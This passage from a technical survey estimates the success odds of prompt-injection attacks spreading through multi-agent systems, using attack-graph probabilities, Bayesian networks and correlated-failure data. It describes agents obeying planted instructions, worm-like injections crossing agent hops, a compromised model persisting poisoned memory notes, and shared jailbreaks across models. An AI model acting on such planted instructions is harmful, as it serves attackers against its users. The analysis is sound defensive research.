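The hop rates from *AgentWorm* are thus close to pure compliance rates, and using them unchanged assumes that every agent on the route encounters the attack. At 0.86 per hop, an injected link has a 47% chance of crossing five hops. If each agent had a 50% chance of encountering the link, the rate per hop would be 0.43 and the chance of crossing all five would be 1.5%. Zhang and colleagues expect lower rates outside the laboratory, where an attacker's message competes with ordinary traffic and people may notice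 a suspicious request.

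## Probabilistic attack graphs for computer networks: combining routes that overlap or loop

The OpenClaw tests followed one chain of agents at a time. In most agent graphs, several routes lead to the same target, and they may share steps or return to an agent the attack has already passed through. Network security researchers have worked on how to combine success rates in such graphs since the 2000s. Their methods address only that problem, and they mostly solve it for systems the size of a typical agent program. The probabilities the researchers put into the calculation are much less reliable than the methods.

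### Conditions and exploits

In 2008, Wang, Islam and colleagues, in *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric*, proposed a metric for graphs with two kinds of node. An exploit is a step the attacker takes, such as a remote login. A condition is something that exploits require or produce, such as an ordinary user's access to a server. Each exploit e has an individual score p(e), the probability that an attacker carries it out once all its conditions hold. From these the metric calculates cumulative scores, written P, for how likely the attacker is to get that far from the start:

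- An exploit needs all its conditions, so P(e) = p(e) × P(c1) × P(c2) × ...
- Any one of several exploits can establish a condition, so with two exploits, P(c) = P(e1) + P(e2) − P(e1) × P(e2).

The second formula is the earlier rule for alternative routes, 1 − (1 − P(e1)) × (1 − P(e2)), multiplied out.

In Wang and colleagues' example, an attacker can get into a file server in two ways. One exploits a flaw in the file-transfer service (score 0.8) and then uses a remote login (score 0.9), for a cumulative score of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The other exploits a flaw in the secure login program (score 0.1). The score for access to the server is 0.72 + 0.1 − (0.72 × 0.1) = 0.748.

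Both formulas assume that exploits succeed or fail independently, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave dependence to future work. The two routes into the file server share no step, so 0.748 is right if the exploits are independent. But Wang and colleagues interpret an individual score as the share of attackers who can and will carry out the exploit, which makes independence doubtful. A database server in the same example has the same file-transfer flaw, and every route to it uses that flaw and a remote login. The formulas give a probability of 0.87 for ordinary access to this server, because an attacker who fails to enter it directly can try again from the file server. If attackers fail because they lack skill, though, an attacker who can't use the flaw on one machine can't use it on the other either. The probability would then be 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

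### Routes that share a step

In the earlier research-agent example, both routes begin with the same hop, and three methods give three different probabilities that the attacker reaches either tool.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best route only | The larger of 0.020 and 0.015 | 0.020 |
| Routes treated as independent | 1 − 0.980 × 0.985 | 0.0347 |
| Shared hop counted once | 0.10 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.85) | 0.032 |

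The formulas of Wang and colleagues give 0.0347. They keep a single number for each node, so they combine the two routes without accounting for the fact that both depend on the research agent.

Homer, Zhang and colleagues (2013) show in *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs* how much treating overlapping routes as independent can overstate risk. In their example, an attacker needs one exploit to gain a first privilege and can then use any of five others to gain a second. Each exploit works half the time. The correct probability of gaining the second privilege is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 0.48, but treating the five routes as independent gives 0.76. They also found that routes in the attack graphs they generated from production systems were rarely independent and often shared exploits.

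If the individual steps are independent, the two simple methods still give limits on the correct answer. It can't be lower than the probability of the most likely route or higher than the result of treating the routes as independent. In the research-agent example, these limits are 0.020 and 0.0347, which may be close enough for many decisions. In Homer and colleagues' example, they are 0.25 and 0.76, so the full calculation is worth doing. ATAG's highest-score rule gives the lower limit, provided that the scores along each route are correct.

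When an attack needs two conditions that both depend on the same step, counting that step twice makes the estimated probability too low rather than too high, as in ATAG's score for the e-mail responder.

Some programs use the likeliest route because it is quick to find. *FASHION* (Callahan, Curry and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that searches for a network configuration that carries the necessary traffic at low risk. The search compares so many configurations that Wang and colleagues' metric would be far too slow. FASHION instead averages two simpler measures, the risk of the likeliest route and the total damage if every reachable exploit succeeded. In all the test networks, this average ranked configurations in the same order as Wang and colleagues' metric. The average is therefore a good guide for choosing between configurations, but it isn't a probability of compromise.

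### Bayesian attack graphs

A Bayesian network handles shared steps correctly. It is a directed graph without cycles in which every node has a conditional probability table, which lists the node's probability for each combination of states of its parents, the nodes with arrows leading into it. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2015) describes two kinds of table for attack graphs. An AND node has probability zero unless the attacker has all the preconditions. An OR node has probability zero if the attacker has none of them, and otherwise its probability is 1 minus the chance that every available exploit fails.

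In the research-agent example, "at least one tool obeys the attacker" is an OR node with the planner and the coding agent as parents. Each tool obeys a compromised agent half the time.

| Planner | Coding agent | Probability that at least one tool obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Not compromised | Not compromised | 0 |
| Compromised | Not compromised | 0.50 |
| Not compromised | Compromised | 0.50 |
| Compromised | Compromised | 0.75 |

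Once the attacker has compromised the research agent, the last three rows have probabilities of 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12. Multiplying each row's result by its probability and adding the products gives 0.14 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.32. Multiplying this by 0.10, the probability of compromising the research agent, gives the correct answer, 0.032. The method works because the two routes are independent once the state of the research agent is known. When routes share several steps, Homer and colleagues calculate the result for every combination of success and failure at those steps, then average the results, weighted by each combination's probability.

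The network can also update its probabilities after an incident. Suppose the mail tool has sent the attacker's message. On this graph, that can happen only if the research agent has been compromised, so the probability that the shell also runs the attacker's command rises from 0.015 to 0.15, whereas the independence formula would leave it at 0.015. A developer who sees the message should therefore check the coding agent immediately.

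### The cost of exact answers

The simplest exact method lists every combination of compromised and uncompromised nodes, and the number of combinations doubles with each node added. Muñoz-González and colleagues calculate that a table for 40 nodes would need 8,192 gigabytes of memory.

Better methods avoid building the full table. Variable elimination removes one node at a time, combining only the tables that include it and summing over its two states. For a seven-node graph, this reduces the largest table from 128 entries to 16, and swapping the first two nodes in the removal order reduces it to 8. The junction tree method groups nodes into overlapping clusters and stores intermediate results, so one round of calculation gives the probability of every node. In tests on random graphs of 130 nodes with at most two parents each, the junction tree took less than a second on average, while variable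 elimination with a random order took almost 1,000 seconds. Part of the difference came from the junction tree's better removal order.

No known method is fast on every graph. Calculating these probabilities exactly is NP-hard, so the time needed probably grows exponentially in the worst cases. Dense graphs are the hardest, while graphs made of small clusters with few links between them are much easier. On those clustered graphs, the junction tree could update 1,000 nodes in under a second after new evidence of an attack.

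For larger graphs, *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2016) proposes loopy belief propagation, which repeatedly updates each node's probability from its neighbours' results until the probabilities settle. The results are exact when the graph's routes never rejoin and approximate otherwise, but the running time grows only in proportion to the number of nodes. In the paper's tests on synthetic graphs, the typical error (root mean squared) was below 0.03.

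Muñoz-González and colleagues argue that such errors are acceptable because administrators mainly use the probabilities to rank threats, and the inputs are rough estimates anyway. This is reasonable for a server with a 0.47 probability of compromise. But an error of 0.03 is almost as large as the 0.032 probability in the research-agent example, so a developer of a well-defended system would need a more precise method.

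Most agent programs are small enough to calculate the probability of compromise exactly. In its comparison on 60 programs, AgentFlow built agent graphs with a median of 17 nodes. Even a full probability table covering every combination of 17 yes-or-no nodes has only 131,072 entries and fits in about a megabyte. Computing time and memory would become a problem for large populations of agents that can all contact one another.

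### Cycles and the first visit

A Bayesian network can't contain a cycle, a path of arrows that leads back to its starting point. Cycles are common in computer networks, where an attacker might use a web server to infect an employee's workstation or use the workstation to attack the web server.

To see the problem, suppose that the planner and the coding agent can also send each other messages, and that a compromised agent takes over the other half the time. The research agent has already given way, and as before it takes over the planner directly with probability 0.40 and the coding agent with probability 0.30. Applying the formula for alternatives to each agent gives two equations that depend on each other:

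P(planner) = 1 − 0.60 × (1 − 0.50 × P(coding agent))

P(coding agent) = 1 − 0.70 × (1 − 0.50 × P(planner))

The solution is 0.55 for the planner and 0.49 for the coding agent. Both are too high because part of the planner's probability comes from attacks that went from the planner to the coding agent and back.

Wang and colleagues solve this by counting only the first time an attacker reaches a node. To calculate a node's score, they delete the arrows that leave it, along with anything the attacker can then no longer reach. For the planner, this deletes the arrow to the coding agent. The attack can still reach the planner directly, with probability 0.40, or through the coding agent after the research agent has compromised it, with probability 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. The planner's score is therefore 1 − 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.49. The same procedure gives 0.44 for the coding agent.

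Each node needs its own version of the graph because permanently deleting one arrow from a cycle would not always work. If an attack can enter the cycle at only one point, the arrow back to that point can be deleted. If every exploit in the cycle first requires another exploit in it, the attacker can never enter, and all the scores in the cycle are zero. But the research agent can reach both the planner and the coding agent directly, so each arrow between those two could be part of the attacker's first visit to the agent it points to.

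Matthews, Mace and colleagues (2020) make the same objection to permanent deletion in *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs*. In their example network, deleting the arrow from the web server to the workstations would remove a real route for an attacker who enters through the web server. Their algorithm detects cycles during the calculation and leaves the graph intact, and it handled graphs of 15,000 nodes. An intact graph is also easier for a security analyst to check by hand.

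Routes can still share steps after cycles are removed. In the extended example, the planner and the coding agent are now more likely to be compromised together. Enumerating the combinations gives a probability of 0.038 that at least one tool carries out the injected instruction, up from 0.032 without the messages. Combining the two first-visit scores as if they were independent would give 0.041.

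The first-visit rule is still in use. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (Herttuainen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a cycle between a database server and an engineering workstation in a model of a power company's network.

### Agents that exchange messages repeatedly

The rule assumes monotonicity, meaning that attackers never lose a privilege once they have gained it. This is usually reasonable for computer networks but less reliable for agents, because an agent may stop following planted instructions when its context is cleared, unless it has saved them to a file, as in the OpenClaw attack.

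Each message can also give the attacker another chance. In the research-agent example, the 0.40 probability for the hop to the planner covers a single handover. Three independent messages would raise it to 0.78, and route A's probability from 0.020 to 0.039. The first-visit rule still applies, since an agent can be compromised for the first time only once, but the edge rate has to cover all the messages sent in the period.

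A developer can handle both problems by giving each agent a separate node for each round of messages. Arrows run only from one round to the next, so the graph has no cycles, and an agent can be compromised in round two and clean in round three. With the example's three agents and two tools, ten rounds make 50 nodes, far too many for a full table. Since each round depends only on the one before it, variable elimination never needs a table for more than two rounds, which is at most 1,024 entries. But this method requires measuring how often an agent recovers and whether a second message works as often as the first.

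The type of harm also affects whether repeat visits matter. *Network Modelling in Analysing Cyber-related Graphs* (Kuikka, Pykälä and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of its calculation, one that forbids routes from returning to a node and one that allows repeated effects. The first suits password theft, because an attacker has to steal a password only once. The second may be better for unwanted payments, because each repetition costs more money.

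### Turning severity scores into probabilities

All these methods need a probability for each exploit. Researchers have usually taken it from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard that rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Its access complexity component describes how hard a flaw is to exploit once the attacker can reach the target. *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, converts access complexity to a probability as follows.

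| Access complexity | Probability that the exploit succeeds |
|---|---|
| High | 0.2 |
| Medium | 0.6 |
| Low | 0.9 |

Homer and colleagues use the same three numbers. They describe the scheme as a simple one for experiments and call for more research on assigning the values. The numbers therefore lack the main advantage of an attack success rate, which is that it comes from counting attempts and successes.

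Singhal and Ou apply the table to a small company network. The flaw in the web server has high complexity, the one in the database server medium, and the one in the workstations' browser low. They also assume a probability of 0.8 that an employee opens a malicious page, and 0.5 that an employee picks up an infection from the company's own web server once an attacker controls it. An attacker can reach the database from either the web server or a workstation. The calculated probability that the database is compromised is 0.47. Patching the web server lowers it only to 0.43, while patching the workstations lowers it to 0.12.

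A reader can check the 0.47 by hand. The attacker takes over the web server with probability 0.2. In the other 80% of cases, the attacker can take over a workstation with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The exploit of the database flaw then succeeds with probability 0.6, so the result is (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.72) × 0.6 = 0.466. Ignoring the overlap between the web server and the workstations would give 0.474, which also rounds to 0.47.

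The choice of conversion matters much more. CVSS scores the web server's flaw 7.6 for overall severity and 4.9 for exploitability, which combines access complexity with whether the attacker needs local access or a password. Muñoz-González and colleagues divide the exploitability score by 10, which would give a probability of 0.49. Dividing the overall severity score by 10 would give 0.76, compared with 0.2 in the table. For the route from the web server to the database, the table gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The database flaw has a severity score of 8.5, so the severity scores give 0.76 × 0.85 ≈ 0.65, more than five times as much.

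Severity is the worst of the three scores to convert into a probability because it includes the damage that an exploit would cause. Singhal and Ou describe a flaw in an antivirus program that an attacker can exploit only from a local account, and only when another user scans a folder with an extremely long path. Its exploitability score is 1.9, but its severity score is 6.2 because the damage would be complete. Converting the severity score would make this difficult attack look likely to work. A developer would make the same mistake with agents by using a tool's danger to estimate the chance that an injection reaches it.

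Combining many flaws on one machine adds another difficulty. Herttuainen and colleagues divide each flaw's exploitability score by the highest possible score, then calculate the probability that at least one flaw works, assuming the flaws are independent. Ten flaws with a probability of 0.4 each give 0.994. The paper mentions that one piece of software can have tens or even hundreds of flaws. With that many flaws, nearly every edge has a probability close to 1, and the calculation adds little to a reachability analysis.

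Kuikka and colleagues deal with the uncertainty more openly by multiplying the converted scores by an adjustable factor and repeating the calculation over a range of values for that factor. This shows whether a ranking stays the same when all the probabilities are too high or too low. Only a comparison with real attacks could show which value of the factor is right.

### Estimating stages instead of flaws

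A more recent approach does not model individual flaws. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate how much AI could help people attack ordinary networks. They considered building an attack tree for a typical network but decided against it because no single network represents a whole class of targets, data on specific configurations is scarce, and experts would have to estimate too many conditional probabilities.

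Another approach divides each attack into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, such as getting in, stealing passwords and moving to other machines. The attack succeeds only if every stage in the scenario does. By the chain rule, its probability is the product of the stage probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier stages succeeded. The estimates come from past incidents and expert judgement.

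To avoid double counting, Murray and colleagues leave out the separate stage for avoiding detection, or set it to 100%, where the probabilities of other stages already include it. They also recognise that an attacker who has found one way to move between machines may find the next move easier. If the first move worked half the time and each of the next two worked 90% of the time, all three would succeed with probability 0.41, whereas using 0.5 for every move would give 0.13. The experts therefore give one joint probability for all uses of a method in an attack. A tester could do the same for an injection that has to pass through three similar agents.

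Their model also distinguishes between an attacker who can try several techniques and one who has to choose. In the research-agent example, the probability is 0.032 if the attacker can pursue both routes with the planted text. If the attacker can pursue only one, the best choice is route A, and the probability is 0.020. In that case, the best-route method is exact.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), experts give a most likely value and a confidence interval for each quantity. A computer then repeatedly draws a random value from each resulting distribution and combines the values. The result is a distribution instead of a single number, so it keeps the uncertainty that a conversion table leaves out.

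Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. Unlike an attack graph, a chain of general stages also can't show which connection to remove in a particular system.

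## Two agents on one model: how often they fail together

Attack graph methods can count a shared step once, but they treat the remaining steps as independent. That assumption is doubtful when two agents run on the same language model, since both may respond to a planted text in the same way even if no edge connects them. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often two agents fail on the same task, and how much this changes when one of them runs on a different model. The experiment tested independence on ordinary mistakes, without an attacker, so applying the results to prompt injection is an inference.

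### 18,000 two-agent missions

In August 2026, the researchers gave pairs of agents 18,000 small jobs, or missions, in retail and finance, such as totalling an order or checking a transaction against a limit and a watchlist. The first agent passed its work to the second. Each agent had a contract, a list of rules for its behaviour, and failed if it broke any of the strict ones. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, checked the rules. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, sample sizes and main statistic before collecting any results.

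The first agent always ran on Mistral Small, a mid-sized open model, and failed on 38% to 39% of missions. The second agent ran on the same model in 6,000 missions, on a smaller Mistral model in another 6,000, and on Google's Gemma 3 in the rest.

| Second agent's model | Second agent failed | Both failed | Independence product | Both failed, if either did | Phi | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
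| Mistral Small | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% | 0.92 | 784 |
| Ministral 8B | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% | 0.75 | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.4% | 0.82 | 107 |

Phi is the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. The odds ratio divides the second agent's odds of failing when the first fails by its odds of failing when the first succeeds, so it is 1 if the outcomes are independent.

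With Mistral Small in both roles, at least one agent failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of those. The second agent failed on 92% of the missions the first had failed, but on 1.4% of the others.

The handover probably explains part of this, because the second agent starts from the first one's faulty work. But it can't explain all of it, because the link also appeared in two smaller sets of missions in which the agents worked separately and never saw each other's output. In one of these sets, which included two agents on Mistral Small, both of those agents failed 83% of the missions that at least one of them failed.

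Two other features of the design may have increased the overlap. The researchers ran the models with little randomness, which makes copies of a model behave more alike. They also drew the missions from only six task generators, and if a model nearly always fails one kind of task, its copies will tend to fail those tasks together.

The dependence could be stronger or weaker in a real attack than it was here. An attacker who knows that two agents share a model can look for a text that works well on that model, which would make the agents fail together more often. But the agents may have different instructions, and one may read a reworded version of what the other read, which could make them fail together less often. The phi of 0.92 is a good reason to distrust the independence product, but it doesn't measure how often two agents obey the same injection.

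### A different model and a different vendor

Changing the second agent's model weakened the link between the two agents' failures. The odds ratio fell from 784 to 131 with the smaller Mistral model and to 107 with Gemma. Both reductions were statistically significant, as were the corresponding reductions in the two sets of missions where the agents worked separately.

Switching from another Mistral model to Google's made no consistent further difference. The researchers had predicted that it would, and they report that the prediction failed. The overlap in the table rises from 73.6% to 79.4%, mostly because Ministral 8B is a weaker model. It failed alone on 757 missions, compared with 225 for Gemma, and those extra failures lower the overlap whether or not the other failures are linked. The odds ratio is less affected by how often each agent fails, and the difference between 131 and 107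 is within sampling error. In one of the two smaller sets, the odds ratio fell with the change of vendor, but the overlap hardly changed.

Bhardwaj and colleagues disclose that they chose to emphasise the odds ratio after seeing the data. They also tested only one alternative model from each vendor, and those models differ from Mistral Small in ability as well as in origin. The result therefore doesn't support a general rule that vendors are irrelevant.

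Running the second agent on a different model reduced the error from multiplying failure rates much less than the odds ratios suggest. The two agents failed together 2.5 times as often as the product of their separate failure rates predicts when they shared a model, and 2.4 times as often when the second ran on Gemma. Both ratios were close to the maximum possible, because two agents can't fail together more often than the more reliable one fails.

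When failures are rare, the ratio can be much larger. In another test, the first agent ran on Grok 4.5, a stronger model from another company, and failed on only 33 of 1,901 missions. The second agent, on Mistral Small, failed on all 33 and on 80 others. If the failures were independent, both agents would be expected to fail on 0.10% of missions, but both failed on 1.7%, a rate 17 times as high. The agents worked in sequence, so bad handovers may explain much of the correlation. But low failure rates allow a large ratio whatever the cause, and attacks on well-defended agents succeed at similarly low rates.

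### The direction of the error

Suppose a company pays an invoice only if both a payments agent and a reviewing agent approve it. An attacker plants an instruction in the invoice, which both agents read. In separate tests, each agent obeys such instructions 10% of the time. The probability that both obey is

P(both) = p₁ × p₂ + covariance,

where the covariance measures how far the two outcomes go together. For yes-or-no outcomes, it equals

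phi × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

If the agents are independent, phi is zero and the probability that both fail is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. If phi is 0.9, close to the value for two copies of Mistral Small, the covariance is 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and the probability is 0.091. In that case the reviewer reduces the risk by only 9%, although the company thinks it has made the attack ten times less likely to succeed.

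The chain rule gives the same 0.091, which is 0.10 times the reviewer's conditional rate of 0.91. A tester who tried the reviewer only on instructions that had already fooled the payments agent would measure 0.91 directly and wouldn't need the covariance.

If the attacker needs only one of the agents, the relevant probability is that at least one obeys, which is p₁ + p₂ − P(both). Underestimating P(both) therefore overestimates this probability.

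| What the attack needs | Independent agents | Phi of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents | 0.010 | 0.091 |
| Either agent | 0.190 | 0.109 |

This confirms the earlier warning that positive dependence makes a long route riskier than the product of its step rates, and makes an extra route add less risk than it would if the routes were independent. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) proves the same two results for agents that classify network traffic in stages.

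An attack that must pass several defences succeeds only if every defence fails, so the defences are redundant parts. If their failures are positively dependent, multiplying their failure probabilities underestimates the attack's chance of success. The defences are easy to mistake for what engineers call a series system, in which all components must work, and there positive dependence has the opposite effect. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that it makes a two-part series system more reliable than the product of its parts' reliabilities.

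Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to have made a mistake of this kind in *SYNCHAIN*, which studies a compromised model that writes poisoned notes and scripts for its own later use. For the poison to survive from one task to the next, the agent has to retrieve it, preserve it when summarising its memory, and act on it. In an appendix, they multiply the probabilities of these three events and treat the product as an upper limit on the probability of survival. They argue that the limit still holds if the failures are positively correlated, because the correlation would push joint survival below the product.

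The sign is wrong, because if two failures tend to happen together, so do the two successes. The two covariances are equal. The appendix's own example of a shared cause, an overflowing context window, illustrates this. Suppose an overflow happens 10% of the time and always prevents both retrieval and preservation, and nothing else prevents either. Each step then succeeds 90% of the time, and the product is 81%, but the poison gets through both steps 90% of the time. With three events, pairwise correlations alone don't determine the joint probability, but a shared cause like this one still raises it above the product. A correct ceiling is therefore the smallest of the three probabilities, not their product. This error doesn't affect the attack success rates that Zhang and colleagues measured.

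### Inputs that are hard for every version

Software engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write versions of the same program separately and taking a vote among the outputs. In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a model of why the versions might fail together even if the teams never communicated. Some inputs are harder than others, and most teams get those wrong.

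Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Two versions written independently both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the independence product, and the variance is the covariance from the previous formula. Because the variance can't be negative, the product is never higher than the rate at which both agents fail, and it equals that rate only if every input is equally hard.

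For prompt injection, the inputs are the planted texts and the versions are the models. Suppose a fifth of an attacker's texts work against any given model half the time and the rest never work. Each model then fails 10% of the time. Two models reading the same text both fail in 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 5% of cases, which is five times the 1% given by multiplying their individual rates, although neither model influences the other.

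The same reasoning explains why copies of one model fail together even more often. If a model always responded to a given text the same way, its failure probability would be 0 or 1 for every text. Two copies given the same text would then either both fail or both resist, so P(both) would equal the rate for one copy. Real models vary somewhat from run to run, so one copy sometimes fails when the other doesn't.

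Anthropic's browsing test of Fable 5.1 supports a rough estimate based on real injections. All 29 successful attacks fell within ten of the 110 scenarios. Suppose two copies of the model each face a different one of the ten attempts in the same randomly chosen scenario. If their failures were independent, both would fail 0.0264², or 0.07%, of the time. Even if the 29 successes were spread as evenly as possible over the ten scenarios, both would fail about 0.57% of the time, eight times as often. A less even spread would widen the gap. This estimate treats repeated attempts as tests of separate copies, which is reasonable if the attacker didn't learn much between attempts.

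Evidence from ordinary errors also supports shared difficulty. Li tested two-stage traffic classifiers built on six open models and found correlations between the stages' errors ranging from about 0 to 0.78, depending on the task. After comparing stages on the same model with stages on different models, Li attributed the dependence to hard inputs, not to the shared model. In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, sharing a model did strengthen the link, but it was still strong for agents working separately on different vendors' models, with an odds ratio of at least 18. That fits a mixture of missions that are hard for every model and missions that are hard for one particular model.

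Li also found that a tester's definition of failure can create an artificial correlation. When the second stage's labels were subdivisions of the first stage's, an error in the first almost guaranteed an error in the second, and the measured correlation was close to 1. Injection tests have the same problem if they count a later stage as successful only when an earlier one has succeeded.

The Eckhardt-Lee model assumes that all versions come from one population, so the same inputs tend to be hard for each. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended it to versions developed by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance then becomes a covariance between the two patterns, which can be negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. In that case, two models would fail together at a rate below the product of their individual failure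 rates.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, may have found such a case. They asked three models from different developers to read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals and combined the answers by majority vote. On chemicals with several hazard statements, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 7 in 69, and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B made 30 in 70. If their errors were independent, Gemini and Qwen would both fail in about three runs, but the vote failed only once.

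This is weak evidence of negative dependence, because the 70 runs covered only seven chemicals. All of Gemini's errors came from one chemical, and Qwen failed on three. Even if difficulty were unrelated between the models, there would be a 4 in 7 chance that Gemini's errors fell on a chemical Qwen could read.

### Errors and attacks shared by different models

Larger studies of ordinary questions have found that models from different companies make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the three wrong options. In a second dataset with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

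Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. If this pattern has continued with newer models, choosing the best model from each of three companies is a poor way to get three independent answers.

The 90% figure measures whether both models are wrong, not whether they give the same wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, separate the two by multiplying the probability that both models fail, given that at least one does, by the probability that they then give the same wrong answer. In an exam, wrong answers that differ do less damage because they can't outvote a right one. A prompt injection removes much of that protection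 because the attacker specifies the wrong answer, so two agents that obey an instruction to pay a certain account will both try to pay it.

Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They measured how well two models' answers to open-ended questions compress together in one file, as a sign of how similarly the models produce text. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs whose answers compressed less well together shared fewer wrong answers, though the association was modest (a correlation of −0.22) after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Groups of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than other groups of similar ability, which is a useful gain, but their errors were still far from independent.

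For attacks, the closest evidence comes from jailbreaks. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) counted how many different attack texts it takes to break every model in a group. Their program searches for a text that breaks as many models as possible, sets those models aside, and repeats the search on the rest. For eight models, the count could range from one, if a single text breaks them all, to eight, if no text breaks more than one.

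For a group of eight models from five developers, the average was 5.4 texts. It fell to 4.1 after the researchers trained the models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. In another group of six models, the average fell from 3.3 to 3.1 after the same training, then to 1.7 after further training on outputs attributed to Claude. Many developers train models on the outputs of stronger ones, so models with different names may have inherited the same weaknesses. This may be one reason why changing vendors doesn't reliably reduce shared failures.

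Testing each model separately would largely miss this. In a group of ten small models, the number of texts needed to break 85% of the group fell by 15% during training, while the models' average resistance to attack fell by only 5%. The attacker in these tests had full access to the models and was trying to get harmful answers. An outsider who plants instructions in an e-mail has a harder search, so these numbers can't serve as edge rates.

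### Bounds that need no independence assumption

An analyst who has only separate rates can still limit the answer. The Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds give the lowest and highest probability that m events all happen, whatever the dependence between them:

max(0, p₁ + ... + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ the smallest of the rates.

The upper bound holds because a sequence can't succeed more often than its least likely step. The lower bound holds because the chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' failure probabilities. In the invoice example, the attack that needs both agents has a probability between 0 and 0.10. An attack that can succeed through either agent has a probability between the larger of the two rates and their sum (capped at 1), which is 0.10 to 0.20 here. The same rule gave the earlier range of 0.020 to 0.035 for the research agent's two routes.

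These bounds are often too wide to be useful. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that if four agents each do their jobs correctly 75% of the time, the lower bound on the probability that all four do so together is zero. But in a security estimate for a single route, the upper bound matters more, and it can be informative. If only 0.1% of attacks get past one step on the route, at most 0.1% succeed overall, even if attacks always get past every other step and all the agents share a model. The 0.1% has to be a marginal rate for the same attacker and attacks. A developer with a limited budget could therefore get a conservative estimate by measuring one strong defence very well.

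Joint measurements narrow the range. Suppose that three steps each succeed in 60% of attacks, and that tests of two steps at a time show each pair succeeding together in 46.5%. Out of 100 attacks, step 1 succeeds in 60. Step 2 also succeeds in 46.5 of those 60, and step 3 in 46.5 of them. These two groups must overlap by at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33, so all three steps succeed at least 33% of the time. All three can't succeed more often than any pair does, so the upper bound is 46.5%. With only the three separate rates, the range would be 0% to 60%. Multiplying those rates as if the steps were independent gives 21.6%, which is impossible here because it is below the new lower bound.

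For longer chains, a computer can find the bounds by linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under given constraints. Four steps have 16 possible combinations of success and failure, each with an unknown probability. These probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1, and each measured rate fixes the sum of some of them. Under these constraints, the program finds the lowest and highest possible chance that every step succeeds, and no method could give a narrower range from the same measurements.

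Bhardwaj and colleagues applied this to four copies of Mistral Small on 717 missions. All four agents did their jobs correctly on 53.3% of the missions.

| Measurements used | Range if the rates are exact | Range allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Single agents and pairs | 50.8% to 55.7% | 24.6% to 60.9% |
| Single agents, pairs and triples | 52.7% to 53.4% | 41.2% to 59.6% |

The measurements of triples narrow the range considerably, but the allowance for sampling error is large because it has to cover every measured rate at once. All four agents worked on the same missions, so here it would be better to use their joint result directly. A standard lower confidence limit from the 717 missions is about 50%, compared with 41% from the linear program. The program is more useful when nobody can run the whole chain, for instance because different companies control parts of it. The number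 of combinations doubles with each added step, so this version becomes impractical for chains of dozens of steps.

### Why more data may not help a fitted model

Another option is to fit a statistical model of the dependence between failures. A common choice in reliability work is the one-factor Gaussian copula, which assumes that one hidden, normally distributed factor moves all the components towards success or failure together. It needs only each component's failure rate and the rate at which each pair fails together, and it gives a single estimate instead of a range.

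When three steps each succeed 60% of the time and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time, this model estimates that all three succeed 39.2% of the time. The possible range is 33.0% to 46.5%, and other values in that range fit the measurements equally well. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed a set of probabilities with the same individual and pairwise rates, in which all three succeed 33.0% of the time. They then simulated data from these probabilities and used the fitted model to calculate a lower confidence limit, which should be at or below the true value about 95% of the time.

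| Simulated missions | Share of limits at or below the true value |
|---|---|
| 250 | 36% |
| 500 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 3% |
| 2,000 | 1% |

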